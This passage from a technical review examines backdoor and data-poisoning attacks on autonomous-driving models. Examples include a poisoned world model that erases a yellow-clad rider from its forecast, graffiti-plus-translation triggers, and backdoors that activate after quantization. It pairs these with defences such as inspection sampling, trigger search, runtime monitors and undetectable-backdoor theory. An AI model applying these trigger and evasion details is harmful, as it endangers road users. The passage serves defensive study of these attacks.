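The study presents the attacker as a dishonest company hired to label objects in driving data. Such a company could plausibly alter labels, but this attack requires whole drives in which the ego vehicle takes the wrong action and receives a reward for it, and steering commands normally come from the car's own logs. A supplier of recorded or simulated driving seems a more realistic attacker.

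### A rider who disappears from the forecast

A video world model takes recent camera images and predicts the next ones. To do this, it builds an internal description of how the scene will develop. A second network, the action module, can use this description to choose the car's path.

*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacked two open-source models that work together, the world model VaViM and the action module VaVAM. VaViM receives four frames from the front camera and predicts the next four. VaVAM uses VaViM's internal representation to output points for the ego vehicle to drive through.

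The researchers poisoned clips from nuScenes by inserting an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the first four frames of each clip and leaving the next four, which show no rider, unchanged. From enough of these clips, the model learns that such a rider vanishes and the road is clear.

The planted response is therefore real footage. An inspector who looked only at the future frames would find nothing wrong, but one who watched the whole clip would see a cyclist disappear between two frames.

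Poisoned clips made up 2.5% or 5% of the clips used to fine-tune VaViM. The researchers then froze VaViM and trained the action module, VaVAM, on correct paths only, so no example taught it to drive towards a rider. They tested the two together on clips in which the rider appeared in all four input frames. A path counted as unsafe if the car carried on where it should have slowed, yielded or stopped.

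| Model and rider | Rider missing from forecast | Unsafe path | Both in the same clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, yellow rider | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% poisoned, yellow rider | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% poisoned, yellow rider | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| 5% poisoned, rider in blue | 34.2% | 29.7% | 24.6% |
| 5% poisoned, yellow bicycle | 39.9% | 36.8% | 31.4% |

The two look-alikes had much less effect than the trigger. Their joint rates are still 2 to 2.5 times the 12.5% that the clean model reached with the yellow rider, so the backdoor probably responds in part to anything similar. The paper does not report the clean model's joint rates for the look-alikes, which would settle this. The joint rate for the 5% model also fell to 64.8% when the test included clips with the yellow rider in only some of the input frames.

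Shuai and colleagues argue that the false forecast causes the unsafe path. The two occurred together in 86.2% of clips, but this is weak evidence because events that occur in 92.5% and 90.3% of clips must overlap in at least 82.8%. The clean model provides better evidence, since about two-thirds of its paths were unsafe when its forecast lost the rider, compared with about 6% when the rider remained. Some of both failures could come from clips in which the rider is hard to see. But VaVAM had only correct paths to learn from, so false forecasts are the most likely reason that unsafe paths were much more common after poisoning.

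Ordinary quality checks would not have exposed the backdoor, because the poisoned models did slightly better than the clean fine-tuned one on image quality and on path error in normal scenes. Engineers could convert the internal forecast back into images, but they would see a plausible empty road and would have to compare it with the current camera view to notice that someone was missing.

Some details of the measurement are uncertain. The data audit lists only 28 validation clips for the 5% setting, and no whole number out of 28 gives 92.5%. Most of the yellow-rider percentages would fit a test of 80 clips. Under one description of the unsafe-path measure, any path that ends at least 1.0 units (presumably metres) ahead counts as unsafe. A car braking firmly from city speed travels further than that, so this rule could count some cautious paths as unsafe.

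The tests were also open-loop and used one pair of models, one camera view and riders added by image editing. They do not show whether the car would have hit anyone, or whether VaViM would recover as a real rider came closer and filled more of the image.

The trigger is easy to stage, since it needs only a bicycle and yellow clothes. But it endangers the rider, because the backdoor makes the car ignore them. Where delivery riders wear yellow, the attacker would not need to stage the trigger, and the victims would be people with no part in the attack.

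### Graffiti, translated questions and hidden subnetworks

Two other studies are often relevant to claims about backdoored cars, although neither tested a model that outputs a path.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, poisoned a model that uses images from cameras around the car to answer written English questions about driving scenes. The trigger combines computer-generated graffiti on a wall with a translation of the question into Chinese, and the model was trained to respond to it with a fixed piece of text in its answer. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the trigger worked in every test for both sizes of the model. Averaged over poisoning rates of 2.5, 5 and 10%, it worked in 87% of tests on the smaller model and 90% on the larger.

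Changing the language contributed more to the attack's success than the graffiti did. When each trigger was tested alone, graffiti succeeded in 30% of tests on the smaller model and 12% on the larger, while translation succeeded in 85% and 95%. Someone outside the car can paint a wall but usually can't choose the language of a question put to the car's software.

Wang and colleagues say that the backdoor activates only when both triggers appear together. Their false-alarm rates, which never exceed 0.56%, come from clean examples, which contain neither trigger. They do not report how often the combined backdoor activates on a Chinese question with no graffiti in view. On clean questions, the poisoned models did better than the original on most measures of answer quality but worse on two, including one that compares the longest matching word sequences.

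*VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that contain many smaller networks sharing the same weights. A car could use a large, accurate subnetwork when driving slowly in a storm and a small, fast one in clear weather. The attack changes training so that a backdoor works strongly in one chosen subnetwork and hardly at all in those that differ from it. The trigger was a coloured square, and the planted response was a wrong label.

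The researchers tested two such networks on small photographs of everyday objects and on German traffic signs. On the signs, the trigger succeeded in 75 to 99.6% of cases in the chosen subnetwork. In most other subnetworks, its success rate was close to that of a random guess, but the backdoor did spread to some. They sampled 1,000 subnetworks for each of several versions of the attack on the signs. The highest success rate outside the chosen subnetwork was between 9 and 46% when the training accounted for how much each subnetwork differed from the chosen one, and as high as 82% when it did not.

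A defender who tested subnetworks at random would need to try 66 on average before finding one with a detectable backdoor. That average covers twelve versions of the attack and is raised heavily by a few well-hidden ones, including one that needed 250 tries. Half of the versions needed fewer than 30. The attacker has to know which subnetworks the car selects in which conditions, and the carmaker knows this too, so it can test those subnetworks first instead of choosing at random.

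Georgia Tech's January 2026 news release, *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles*, greatly overstates these results. It claims that the attack can affect any autonomous vehicle that runs on AI, and that it gives hackers control of the vehicle and could let them hold passengers hostage. Oygenblik and colleagues tested the attack on image classifiers, without a car or a driving simulator. A wrong sign label could contribute to an accident, but it would not let anyone steer the vehicle. The attack also works only on networks that switch between subnetworks.

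### Comparing the five attacks

| Attack | What the attacker needs on the road | What the attacker controls in training | Test setting | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Track Attack | A red square in the camera's view | 4 of 40 participating cars | Recorded images and one staged photograph | Larger path error |
| Passing cars | Two cars driven in step | 10% of the drives, including actions and rewards | Closed-loop simulation | Trip not completed |
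| Disappearing rider | An oncoming rider in yellow | 2.5 or 5% of fine-tuning clips | Edited recordings, open-loop | Rider missing from forecast and path unsafe |
| Graffiti and translation | Graffiti in view and a question in Chinese | 2.5 to 10% of training examples | Questions about edited recordings | Planted text in the answer |
| VillainNet | A coloured square and conditions that select the right subnetwork | The whole training process | Image classification | Wrong label |

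The 100% success rate in one study and the 86.2% in the other do not show which backdoor is more dangerous, because the studies measure success differently, as the last column shows. A simulated trip can fail at any point along a route, and up to a third of trips on the harder maps failed without a trigger. The disappearing-rider test counts a single forecast and requires two failures at once.

The passing cars and the yellow rider are the most realistic triggers, because both would look normal to other road users. The cars are harder to arrange, so Messaoud and colleagues did not pursue their own two-car trigger. A red square is easy to display but conspicuous, and its size in the image changes as the car approaches.

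The Off-Track attacker needs the least access to the developer's systems but must control a tenth of the participating cars, which would be many cars in a large fleet. Poisoning a fine-tuning set is probably easier, particularly if a company downloads driving clips or buys them from a small supplier. VillainNet requires someone who can change the training code or publish a poisoned model that others adopt. Someone who can do either could also plant many other backdoors.

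The setup of each of the three driving studies resembles real deployment in a different way. VaViM and VaVAM take camera images and output a path, as many newer driving systems do, but nobody tested the poisoned models by letting them drive. Chen and colleagues let their agents drive, but with tidy simulator data and among other cars controlled by simple rules. The Off-Track Attack used real images from European roads, but altered only the far end of the path. Chen and colleagues leave tests on a physical vehicle to future work, and the only physical trigger in any of the five studies was the computer screen in the Singapore photograph.

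## Looking for backdoors before a model is deployed

An attacker has to plant a backdoor before the vehicle goes on the road, so the developer has time to look for it. The developer can examine the training data, change the training process, or test and repair the finished model. The papers presenting the two main attacks on trajectory predictors report tests of several defences, which had limited success. Most of the evidence on repairing finished models comes from image classifiers, language models and game-playing agents.

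### Paths that leave the road

The future trajectory that an attacker plants is invented, so it may not fit the map. Messaoud and colleagues used a car braking in a set place as the trigger and planted several different responses to it. For each response, they counted how often cars left the road in the data that contained it.

| Poisoning rate | Off-road events, planted curve | Off-road events, planted stop |
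|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 9% | 4% |
| 30% | about 17% | 3% |

The curve figures imply that about 45% of the planted curves leave the road. At 10% poisoning, the clean scenes contribute 4.5 percentage points (5% of 90%), so the planted curves supply the other 4.5. The figure for 30% poisoning gives the same result. At 5% poisoning, the total off-road rate would be about 7%, which might not worry a developer who has never seen a clean version of the data. But about a third of the off-road scenes would be poisoned, so it would be worth inspecting each one.

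Checking for paths that leave the road does not detect the planted stop, because the car brakes in its own lane. An attacker who plants a curve instead can leave out the scenes where the curve would cross the kerb. The disguised attack by Pourkeshavarz and colleagues bends the road to fit the false path, so that path also passes the check.

### Hiding parts of the scene

Messaoud and colleagues also tried masking, which hides part of the input during training so that the model relies less on any one detail. To test whether this weakened the backdoor, they measured how much further masking moved the forecasts from the planted response when the trigger appeared.

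| Hidden during training | Change in ADE at 10% poisoning | Change in ADE at 30% poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| All past positions except the last | +2 m | +0.3 m |
| Half of the past track | +0.5 m | +0.1 m |
| Each car other than the target, with 75% probability | rises to 7.5 m in total | +0.8 m |

When 10% of the training data was poisoned, hiding whole cars nearly removed the backdoor. The model's forecasts were then only about a metre closer to the planted response than those of an untampered model. Hiding cars also reduced accuracy only slightly, raising the average displacement error (ADE) of a model trained on clean data by roughly 0.1 metres.

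At 30% poisoning, the backdoor survived all three kinds of masking. If masking removes each neighbouring car three times out of four, the trigger car remains in a quarter of the poisoned scenes, which is 2.5% of all scenes at 10% poisoning and 7.5% at 30%. Without masking, 5% was enough to implant the backdoor, so an attacker who can poison more data can offset the masking.

### Clustering and random samples

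Clustering looked like the most promising defence in 2023. Messaoud and colleagues used k-means, an algorithm that groups similar items, on the future paths in 9,041 scenes. If the planted paths resemble each other, they should fall into a few clusters, and an inspector who checks some scenes from each cluster should soon find one. In a cluster where half the paths are planted, checking seven scenes gives a 99% chance of finding one, because the chance that all seven are clean is $0.5^7$, or 0.8%. With this method, the inspector needed to check fewer than 200 scenes for a 99% chance of finding a planted path, even when only 5% of the data was poisoned.

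The team reversed this conclusion in April 2024. In the abstract of the new version, Messaoud and colleagues wrote that off-road checks, masking and clustering did not beat manual inspection of random samples. They included no defence experiments in that version, and its conclusion still recommends clustering. For clustering, simple arithmetic supports the abstract. At 5% poisoning, the chance that 90 randomly chosen scenes are all clean is

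$$(1-0.05)^{90}\approx 0.0099$$

If 5% of scenes are poisoned, an inspector who looks at 90 random scenes has a 99% chance of including at least one poisoned scene, without using clustering to choose them. The same chance requires 459 scenes if 1% are poisoned and 4,603 if 0.1% are.

Clustering can add work. Suppose there are ten clusters of equal size and all the planted paths are in one of them, where they make up half the scenes. Seven scenes from each cluster make 70 in total, compared with 90 without clustering. If the planted paths are split evenly between two clusters, they make up a quarter of each, and the same rule requires 17 scenes from each cluster, or 170 in total. A developer doesn't know which case applies, whereas Messaoud and colleagues could calculate the right number because they had planted the paths themselves.

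The off-road check probably beats random inspection for the curve. If a third of the off-road scenes are poisoned, an inspector needs to look at only 12 of them for the same 99% chance of finding at least one poisoned scene.

### Recognising a poisoned scene

All these numbers depend on the inspector recognising a poisoned scene on sight. Messaoud and colleagues state this assumption but did not test it, and it is doubtful for the planted stop. The inspector would see one car brake to a stop and the car ahead of it do the same, which also happens in queues and at red lights.

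An inspector who recognises only one poisoned scene in five needs to check 459 scenes instead of 90 to find a 5% poisoning rate, the same number as for a 1% rate if every poisoned scene were recognised. If no single scene looks wrong, the inspector can't find the poisoning with a sample of any size.

Comparing many scenes may work better than judging each one separately. A developer could group scenes by what a neighbouring car does and compare the target car's future trajectories between groups. For example, a car that brakes behind another normally has little effect on it, so if the car ahead stops unusually often when the one behind brakes, the dataset contains a pattern that traffic does not easily explain.

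The developer can also compare the tracks with the original camera or lidar recordings. If the attacker edited only the tracks, the recordings still show the target driving on. As with the map comparison for disguised scenes, the developer needs a copy that the attacker could not alter.

### Limiting the influence of poisoned scenes

If poisoned scenes get past inspection, the developer can still try to limit their effect on training. Gradient clipping with noise caps large gradients and adds random numbers to them, so that a few odd examples cannot change the model's weights much. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tried this method against their disguised attack and reported the settings that weakened it most.

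| Victim model | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HiVT | 91.1% → 88.5% | 95.3% → 93.3% |
| MMTransformer | 78.6% → 74.0% | 84.2% → 81.6% |

They attribute the poor result to the realism of the altered scenes. The number of scenes is probably another reason, because about 10,300 scenes that each push the weights slightly in the same direction can plant a backdoor without any large gradients. The attack on HiVT also stayed above the 86% it had achieved with randomly chosen scenes, so the defence did not even cancel the benefit of choosing scenes with large gradients.

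Trajectory smoothing removes small irregularities from the recorded tracks before training. It makes predictions less accurate even when nobody has attacked the data, raising the average displacement error (ADE) of a clean HiVT model from 0.66 to 0.78 metres. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues found that smoothing reduced the success rate of the disguised attack only from 91.1% to 88.4%. It reduced the success rate of the undisguised attack to 64.1%.

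Smoothing made the attack much easier to notice. The poisoned model's error in ordinary scenes rose to 2.18 metres, and its clean accuracy fell from 95.3% to 74.2%. A developer who expected an error of about 0.78 metres would probably investigate.

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues attribute most of this 21-point fall to smoothing itself. They subtract the 18% rise in the clean model's error and attribute only the remaining three points to the attack. But the 18% is a relative change in an error measured in metres, while the 21 points are a change in the share of scenes, so subtracting one from the other does not separate the two causes.

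### Looking for separate clusters inside the network

A network converts each input into lists of numbers, called internal representations, before it produces an output. In some backdoored image classifiers, the representations of poisoned images form their own cluster because the network classifies those images by the trigger. A developer can find the cluster and delete the images.

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues looked for such a cluster in AgentFormer, one of the models that take the map as an image. They used t-SNE, which plots representations as points on a plane and is designed to keep similar ones close together. The clean and poisoned scenes were mixed, with no clear boundary. This is unsurprising, since a disguised scene shows a car following a curved road.

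The result is fairly weak evidence against the method in general because it comes from one plot of one model, and reducing many dimensions to two can hide differences that a numerical test would find. The poisoned scenes made by Messaoud and colleagues contain the trigger itself, so they might be easier to separate.

### Reconstructing triggers and repairing models

A company that buys a trained model may have no training data to inspect. For image classifiers, it can try to reconstruct the trigger from the model. Neural Cleanse, a well-known method from 2019, takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign many different images to it. In simplified form, for class $c$ and change $\delta$, it solves

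$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_x \ell\big(F(x+\delta),c\big)+\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert$$

The first term is small when the model labels the changed images $c$, and the second keeps the change small. If changing a few pixels is enough to make the model output "speed limit", while every other class requires changing half the image, the model probably has a backdoor that targets "speed limit".

A defender can't search for a backdoor in a trajectory predictor by trying each output class, because the outputs are continuous. On Argoverse, each forecast is 30 positions, or 60 numbers, and an attacker can plant any plausible combination of them. The planted stop in AutoBot changed with the target's speed, so there was no single false output to search for.

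A small input change with a large effect on the prediction would be only weak evidence of a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues found such changes for predictors that nobody had tampered with, so searching for them could raise false alarms about clean models.

Manoeuvres make the search even harder because, unlike a fixed image patch, they unfold over time and may involve several cars. Chen and colleagues concluded that most existing defences could not be applied directly to their passing-cars attack, because those defences assume a static trigger.

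Repair methods try to remove the backdoor without necessarily reconstructing its trigger. Pruning deletes the neurons or connections that seem to serve the backdoor, and fine-tuning trains the model further on clean data. In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, Yang, Xu and colleagues compared several methods on a classifier of small photographs. The defender had a set of clean images 1% the size of the test set. The table shows the results averaged over nine ordinary backdoor attacks.

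| Repair method | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 95.6% |
| Pruning by activity, then fine-tuning | 24.6% | 89.3% |
| Pruning by weight size (MNP) | 3.4% | 93.2% |
| Logit-margin repulsion | 0.5% | 95.0% |

The averages hide some complete failures. The method in the second row left one attack with a 100% success rate.

Logit-margin repulsion first deliberately ruins the model's accuracy on clean images and treats the class that the damaged model still favours as suspect. It then retrains the model to score the suspect class well below the highest-scoring alternative on images of other classes, and cuts the connections to that class that changed most.

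Each step requires a backdoored class. Multimodal predictors assign probabilities to their forecasts, but the third forecast might be a left turn in one scene and a stop in another, so its probability doesn't correspond to a fixed class.

Ordinary fine-tuning can be applied to a model with any kind of output, but it did little against the human-motion backdoor in *BadHMP*. Pruning can also be applied to a predictor, but the neurons that respond to a braking car are needed in normal traffic. In both cases, a developer who does not know the trigger cannot measure whether the repair worked.

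### Searching for a trigger manoeuvre

The limits on how cars move also help the defender. Suppose a tester controls one simulated car that starts in one of 20 places and chooses one of five accelerations every half-second for two seconds. The car has $20\times5^4=12{,}500$ possible manoeuvres, few enough for a computer to try them all in many test scenes. Two such cars have about 156 million combinations, so trying them all is much less practical.

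In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) search action sequences for backdoor triggers without trying every sequence. They tested agents trained by reinforcement learning, and in their main experiments the trigger was a sequence of actions by another participant. The tester needs a simulator and the agent's responses, but not the agent's weights or training data.

The method is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to choose moves. Each branch of the tree is a possible next action by the opponent. The program simulates what follows and gives the action a high score if the agent then does badly. Let $r_t$ be the agent's reward at step $t$ with the sign reversed, and let $\gamma$ be a factor that reduces the weight of later steps. The score of action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ is

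$$\hat Q(s_t,a_t)=r_t+\gamma\max_{a_{t+1}}\hat Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

Using the maximum, the search scores each action by the worst failure found after it. It tries more actions close to the best one so far and sometimes picks one at random. The program then replays promising sequences to confirm that they reliably cause the failure.

The table gives the share of searches that found a valid trigger within 1,000 simulated episodes. PolicyCleanse, an earlier method, trains a second agent to look for triggers. The first two rows cover simulated robots racing an opponent, and the others cover controllers for a wireless network.

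| Agent | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3% | 61% | 99.7% |
| Ant | 59% | 60% | 95% |
| Network, trigger almost always works | 1% | 95% | 94% |
| Network, trigger works moderately often | 2% | 48% | 91% |
| Network, trigger rarely works | 2% | 12% | 74% |

The method found no triggers in clean agents. The paper acknowledges that the method can miss rare triggers and suggests repeating the search from different random starting points.

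*Plan2Cleanse* also includes a repair that works while the agent is running. When the opponent's action resembles a known trigger, the program simulates alternatives to the agent's action and substitutes the best one. The humanoid's win rate under attack rose from 35% to 53%, but each replacement took about 2,000 simulated steps. PolicyCleanse did better for the ant, with a 40% win rate compared with 31% for Plan2Cleanse.

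None of these tests involved driving, where a bad result is weaker evidence of a backdoor. The tests of UniAD and VAD showed that an aggressive driver can make a clean model crash, so a search that rewards crashes would mostly find dangerous driving rather than backdoors. For a trajectory predictor, a better score might be how far the forecast for one car moves when a car behind it performs a harmless manoeuvre. Clean models also react to irrelevant cars, so the tester would need a clean model for comparison.

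The search also works best when part of the trigger causes part of the failure, because partial failures can guide the next step. A backdoor trained with near-miss examples, like the one by Chen and colleagues, might provide almost no guidance until the search found the whole manoeuvre by chance.

### Backdoors that appear after compression

Developers often compress a network to make it smaller and faster on limited hardware. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small number of values. Pruning deletes weights that seem unimportant. An attacker can train a model so that its backdoor works only after one of these steps.

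For example, suppose an attacker designs a backdoor so that its trigger sends a signal of 1 through ten connections, each with a weight of 0.051, and the backdoor activates if the total exceeds 0.8. In the original model the total is 0.51, so the backdoor stays inactive. If quantization rounds weights to the nearest 0.1, each weight rises by only 0.049, but the total becomes 1.0 and the backdoor activates.

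*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, a 2026 paper, repeats an earlier attack of this kind on image classifiers. An ordinary backdoor succeeded 94.9% of the time in the full-precision model. The quantization backdoor worked only at lower precision, succeeding more than 90% of the time with 8-bit weights. Yang, Xu and colleagues tested a backdoor that pruning activates. Deleting half the weights raised its success rate from 0.40% to 99.99%.

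Inspecting the original model is therefore a poor test for this risk. Defences designed for quantization don't replace the usual checks. In the same comparison, one such defence, EFRAP, reduced the success rate of a quantization backdoor from 99.7% to 0.6%, but ordinary backdoors still succeeded 89% of the time on average.

Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, propose a repair before compression. If $W$ is the list of original weights and $Q(W)$ the rounded list, they calculate the change and move the weights the opposite way:

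$$\delta=Q(W)-W,\qquad W'=W-\alpha\delta$$

The developer then quantizes $W'$. In the example above, $\delta$ is 0.049 for each connection, so with $\alpha=0.1$ the weight falls from 0.051 to 0.0461, which rounds to zero. The method brought attack success close to zero in image classifiers and suppressed harmful behaviour in language models.

In the last step of their algorithm, Yang, Tsai and Yu choose the $\alpha$ with the lowest attack success. Measuring attack success requires examples of the trigger, although they present the method as needing none. A developer without such examples could choose $\alpha$ by accuracy on clean data, but would be less certain that the backdoor is gone.

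Testing one compressed version of a model is not enough if the car will use another. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) reports that backdoors persisted to different degrees under different quantizers, even with the same number of bits. It recommends certifying the model in its final deployed configuration.

These experiments did not include trajectory predictors, but rounding affects their weights in the same way. A developer should run the trigger search on the exact compressed model that will go into the car, and repeat it whenever the compression method changes.

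### What cryptography proves about detection

If common assumptions in cryptography hold, some backdoors cannot be found by any practical test. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* for a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a customer. The company can plant a backdoor so that no efficient algorithm can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one meaningfully better than by guessing.

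Goldwasser and colleagues' first result applies to any classifier if the customer can only submit inputs and see outputs. The trainer adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that is easy to verify but practically impossible to forge without a secret key. The signature can sit in unimportant digits of the input, such as the last digits of a loan amount. If it is valid, the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. A customer without the key cannot find any input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to make such a backdoor survive further training.

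The second result holds even if the customer can see all the weights and the training data. It covers certain models that begin with a layer of random numbers, including networks with one hidden layer. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed training method but chooses the random numbers so that they contain a secret pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are too hard to solve in practice. For one construction, these are problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers also relies on lattice problems.

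Neither result covers an attacker who can only alter training data. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that data poisoning would probably leave detectable traces. A developer who trains its own predictor on purchased recordings therefore has a better chance of finding a backdoor than one that buys a finished model.

A signature trigger would also be very hard to produce by driving. A two-second Argoverse track has 20 positions, or 40 coordinates. To carry a 256-bit signature, which is shorter than most in common use, each coordinate would need about 84 distinguishable values. If the tracker can distinguish positions 10 centimetres apart, the car would have to choose its position freely within a range of more than 8 metres along each axis, every tenth of a second. The attacker would need either access to the digital input or a simpler trigger, which testers are more likely to find.

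*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the theory to deeper networks. It proves a stronger form of undetectability, in which even unlimited computing power gives almost no advantage in telling a backdoored model from a clean one. The backdoor lets its owner make large changes to an input that hardly affect the output. The proof requires a first layer of random weights that training never changes, and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Ordinary trajectory predictors learn their first layer, so the proof does not apply to them.

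*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) studies models closer to those in current use. In its experiments, defences that examine or modify a network's weights were ineffective. Its formal proof covers an idealised setting, not fully trained networks whose weights the defender can see.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest requiring an outside company that trains a model to prove that it followed the agreed procedure. The customer would also have to supply the random numbers used in training or verify where they came from. This approach is expensive and works only if the customer already knows how the model should be trained. Many companies hire a trainer because they lack that knowledge.

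### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defence can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Their methods run the model on random inputs and combine the outputs, rather than running it directly on a suspicious input.

Suppose the correct rule is $f(x)=3x$, but a backdoored model outputs 100 when $x=7$. Because the rule is linear, $f(7)=f(7+u)-f(u)$ for any number $u$. With $u=5$, the model outputs 36 for 12 and 15 for 5, and the difference is the correct answer, 21. The defender picks $u$ at random, so the attacker cannot predict which inputs the defender will use. A few choices of $u$ might hit other corrupted inputs, but the median of many results will still be right if the model is accurate on most inputs.

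The method of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues queries the model on inputs spread across the normal range, where a generally accurate model cannot be wrong too often. Adding small amounts of noise to the input and averaging the outputs is less reliable, because an attacker can corrupt the model's outputs for all inputs near the chosen one.

Their proofs cover tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to certain simple yes-or-no rules such as shallow decision trees. The proofs hold for any model, including one with an undetectable backdoor.

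Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when a model can be defended against a backdoor with a randomly chosen trigger. With unlimited computing power, defending a model is as hard as learning the task. With limited computing power, defence can be easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to include programs whose workings can be hidden.

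A constant-velocity forecast is a linear function of past positions, so the linear method could in principle protect a model that only had to learn that rule. But drivers also brake for junctions and react to each other, and prediction matters most to a planner in those situations. Adding the coordinates of two traffic scenes would not generally produce a realistic third scene. To use this approach for trajectory prediction, researchers would first have to find another relationship for calculating the right forecast for one scene from the forecasts for others.

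## Safety checks while the car is driving

Inspection before release can miss a backdoor, so the car also needs protection that works when nobody knows the trigger. Some checks are designed to keep a false forecast from reaching the planner. Others stop the car from acting dangerously on a forecast that may be false.

### Filtering out vehicles with too much influence

In *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction Models with Backdoors*, the Messaoud team filters the predictor's input as the car drives. The method encodes each vehicle's past motion, computes its attention weight in the forecast for the target vehicle, and removes any vehicle whose weight is unusually high. If a car behind the target normally has a weight of 0.05 and suddenly has 0.7, the filter removes it, and the predictor uses the remaining vehicles. The team reports that this neutralises the triggers without reducing forecast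 accuracy on clean data. The tests included intersections, roundabouts and multi-lane roads.

But a high weight can be correct. If a lorry brakes hard in front of the target, the target will have to brake too, so the lorry should have the most weight in the forecast. If a filter removes the lorry, the predictor will forecast that the target will drive on.

*Super Agents and Confounders* gives an idea of how much such a mistake could affect a forecast. Deleting the vehicles that people had marked as relevant changed the error of two prediction models by 61.7% and 72.7%, while deleting the irrelevant ones changed it by 12.7% and 17.0%. Average accuracy on clean data could hide the problem, because a neighbour's braking is decisive in only a few scenes. A safer design might keep the forecasts made with and without the suspicious vehicle and have the planner prepare for both.

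An attacker who knows about the filter can also try to avoid it. Attention multiplies each vehicle's weight by numbers that describe its motion, so a weight of 0.1 on a value of 50 contributes more than a weight of 0.8 on a value of 5. A backdoor could therefore give the attacking vehicle a low weight and still let it control the forecast. The filter also doesn't work when the target vehicle carries the trigger, as in the attack by Pourkeshavarz and colleagues, because the predictor can't forecast a vehicle the filter has deleted.

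Experiments on other kinds of model have had mixed results. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tested the CleanSight defence against backdoors trained specifically to evade it. One evasion method cut a standard attack's success rate from 100% to 88.4% before CleanSight ran, and CleanSight then brought it close to zero. The researchers argue that a backdoor has to draw the model's attention to its trigger to work.

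*Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention* (2023) tested a defence on a text classifier. The defence reduced one backdoor's success rate from 100% to below 10%, but it weakened only some of the nine triggers that another attack had tied to the model's internal representations. Attackers who can only poison data have less control over these representations than attackers who run the training, so the filter is more likely to work against them.

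### Comparing a forecast with something else

A check on physical limits rejects forecasts that no car could follow. It would miss the stop that Messaoud and colleagues planted in AutoBot, because a real car could make that stop at city speeds. The check would be more useful against *BadDreamer*, where a cyclist vanishes between two frames.

A second predictor can expose a false forecast only if it does not share the backdoor. Two models trained on the same poisoned recordings may both learn the planted response, so the second needs to be trained on separate data or use a simple rule such as constant velocity. Clean models also differ from one another, so some false alarms seem unavoidable. *Super Agents and Confounders* trained the same architecture five times on the same data, and the five models agreed on which neighbours improved a forecast about as often as expected by chance, though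 the forecasts themselves may differ less. A constant-velocity rule would disagree with a good predictor whenever a driver brakes or turns.

Checking how much a forecast changes when one vehicle is removed would also raise false alarms, because models without a backdoor react to irrelevant vehicles too. Roelofs and colleagues found that the forecast error changed by as much as 8 metres in rare scenes when such vehicles were removed.

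The car can also wait and see whether the forecast comes true. Suppose the predictor forecasts that a car travelling at 15 metres per second will stop within two seconds, and the car drives on. After $t$ seconds the forecast is wrong by

$$\frac{15\,t^2}{4}\ \text{metres}$$

The error is 0.15 metres after 0.2 seconds, 0.9 metres after half a second and 3.75 metres after one second. A monitor with a 1-metre threshold would raise an alarm after about half a second. Braking for that long would not cause a rear-end collision in the earlier example with a 20-metre gap. The car would still need another predictor to switch to.

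Published monitors can be slower. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tracks measures such as average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE), and the FDE of a three-second forecast can't be calculated until three seconds have passed. Its monitor uses separate alarm thresholds for easy and difficult traffic to avoid constant alarms at busy junctions.

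*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) watches for a lasting change in the errors, because errors that look harmless in each frame can add up. A simple monitor of this kind keeps a running total $S_t$ of the errors $e_t$ above an allowance $k$:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+e_t-k)$$

For example, a monitor might subtract an allowance of 0.8 metres from each error, add the result to a running total, and raise an alarm when the total reaches 3 metres. One error of 1.4 metres adds 0.6 to the total, which soon falls again if the next errors are small, but five such errors in a row set off the alarm. The published method is more elaborate and has proven limits on delay and false alarms. However, both monitors treat large errors as normal in complex traffic, so an attacker could use the trigger at a busy junction. A brief trigger might also end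 before the total reaches the threshold.

### Error bounds from past driving

Conformal prediction draws a region around each forecast that should contain the true position with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The developer runs the predictor on $n$ recorded scenes that it did not train on and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For an allowed failure rate $\alpha$, the radius of the region is the error at position

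$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

in the sorted list. With 99 scenes and a failure rate of 10%, this is the 90th smallest error. If it is 2.1 metres, the planner keeps the ego vehicle out of a circle of that radius around each predicted position.

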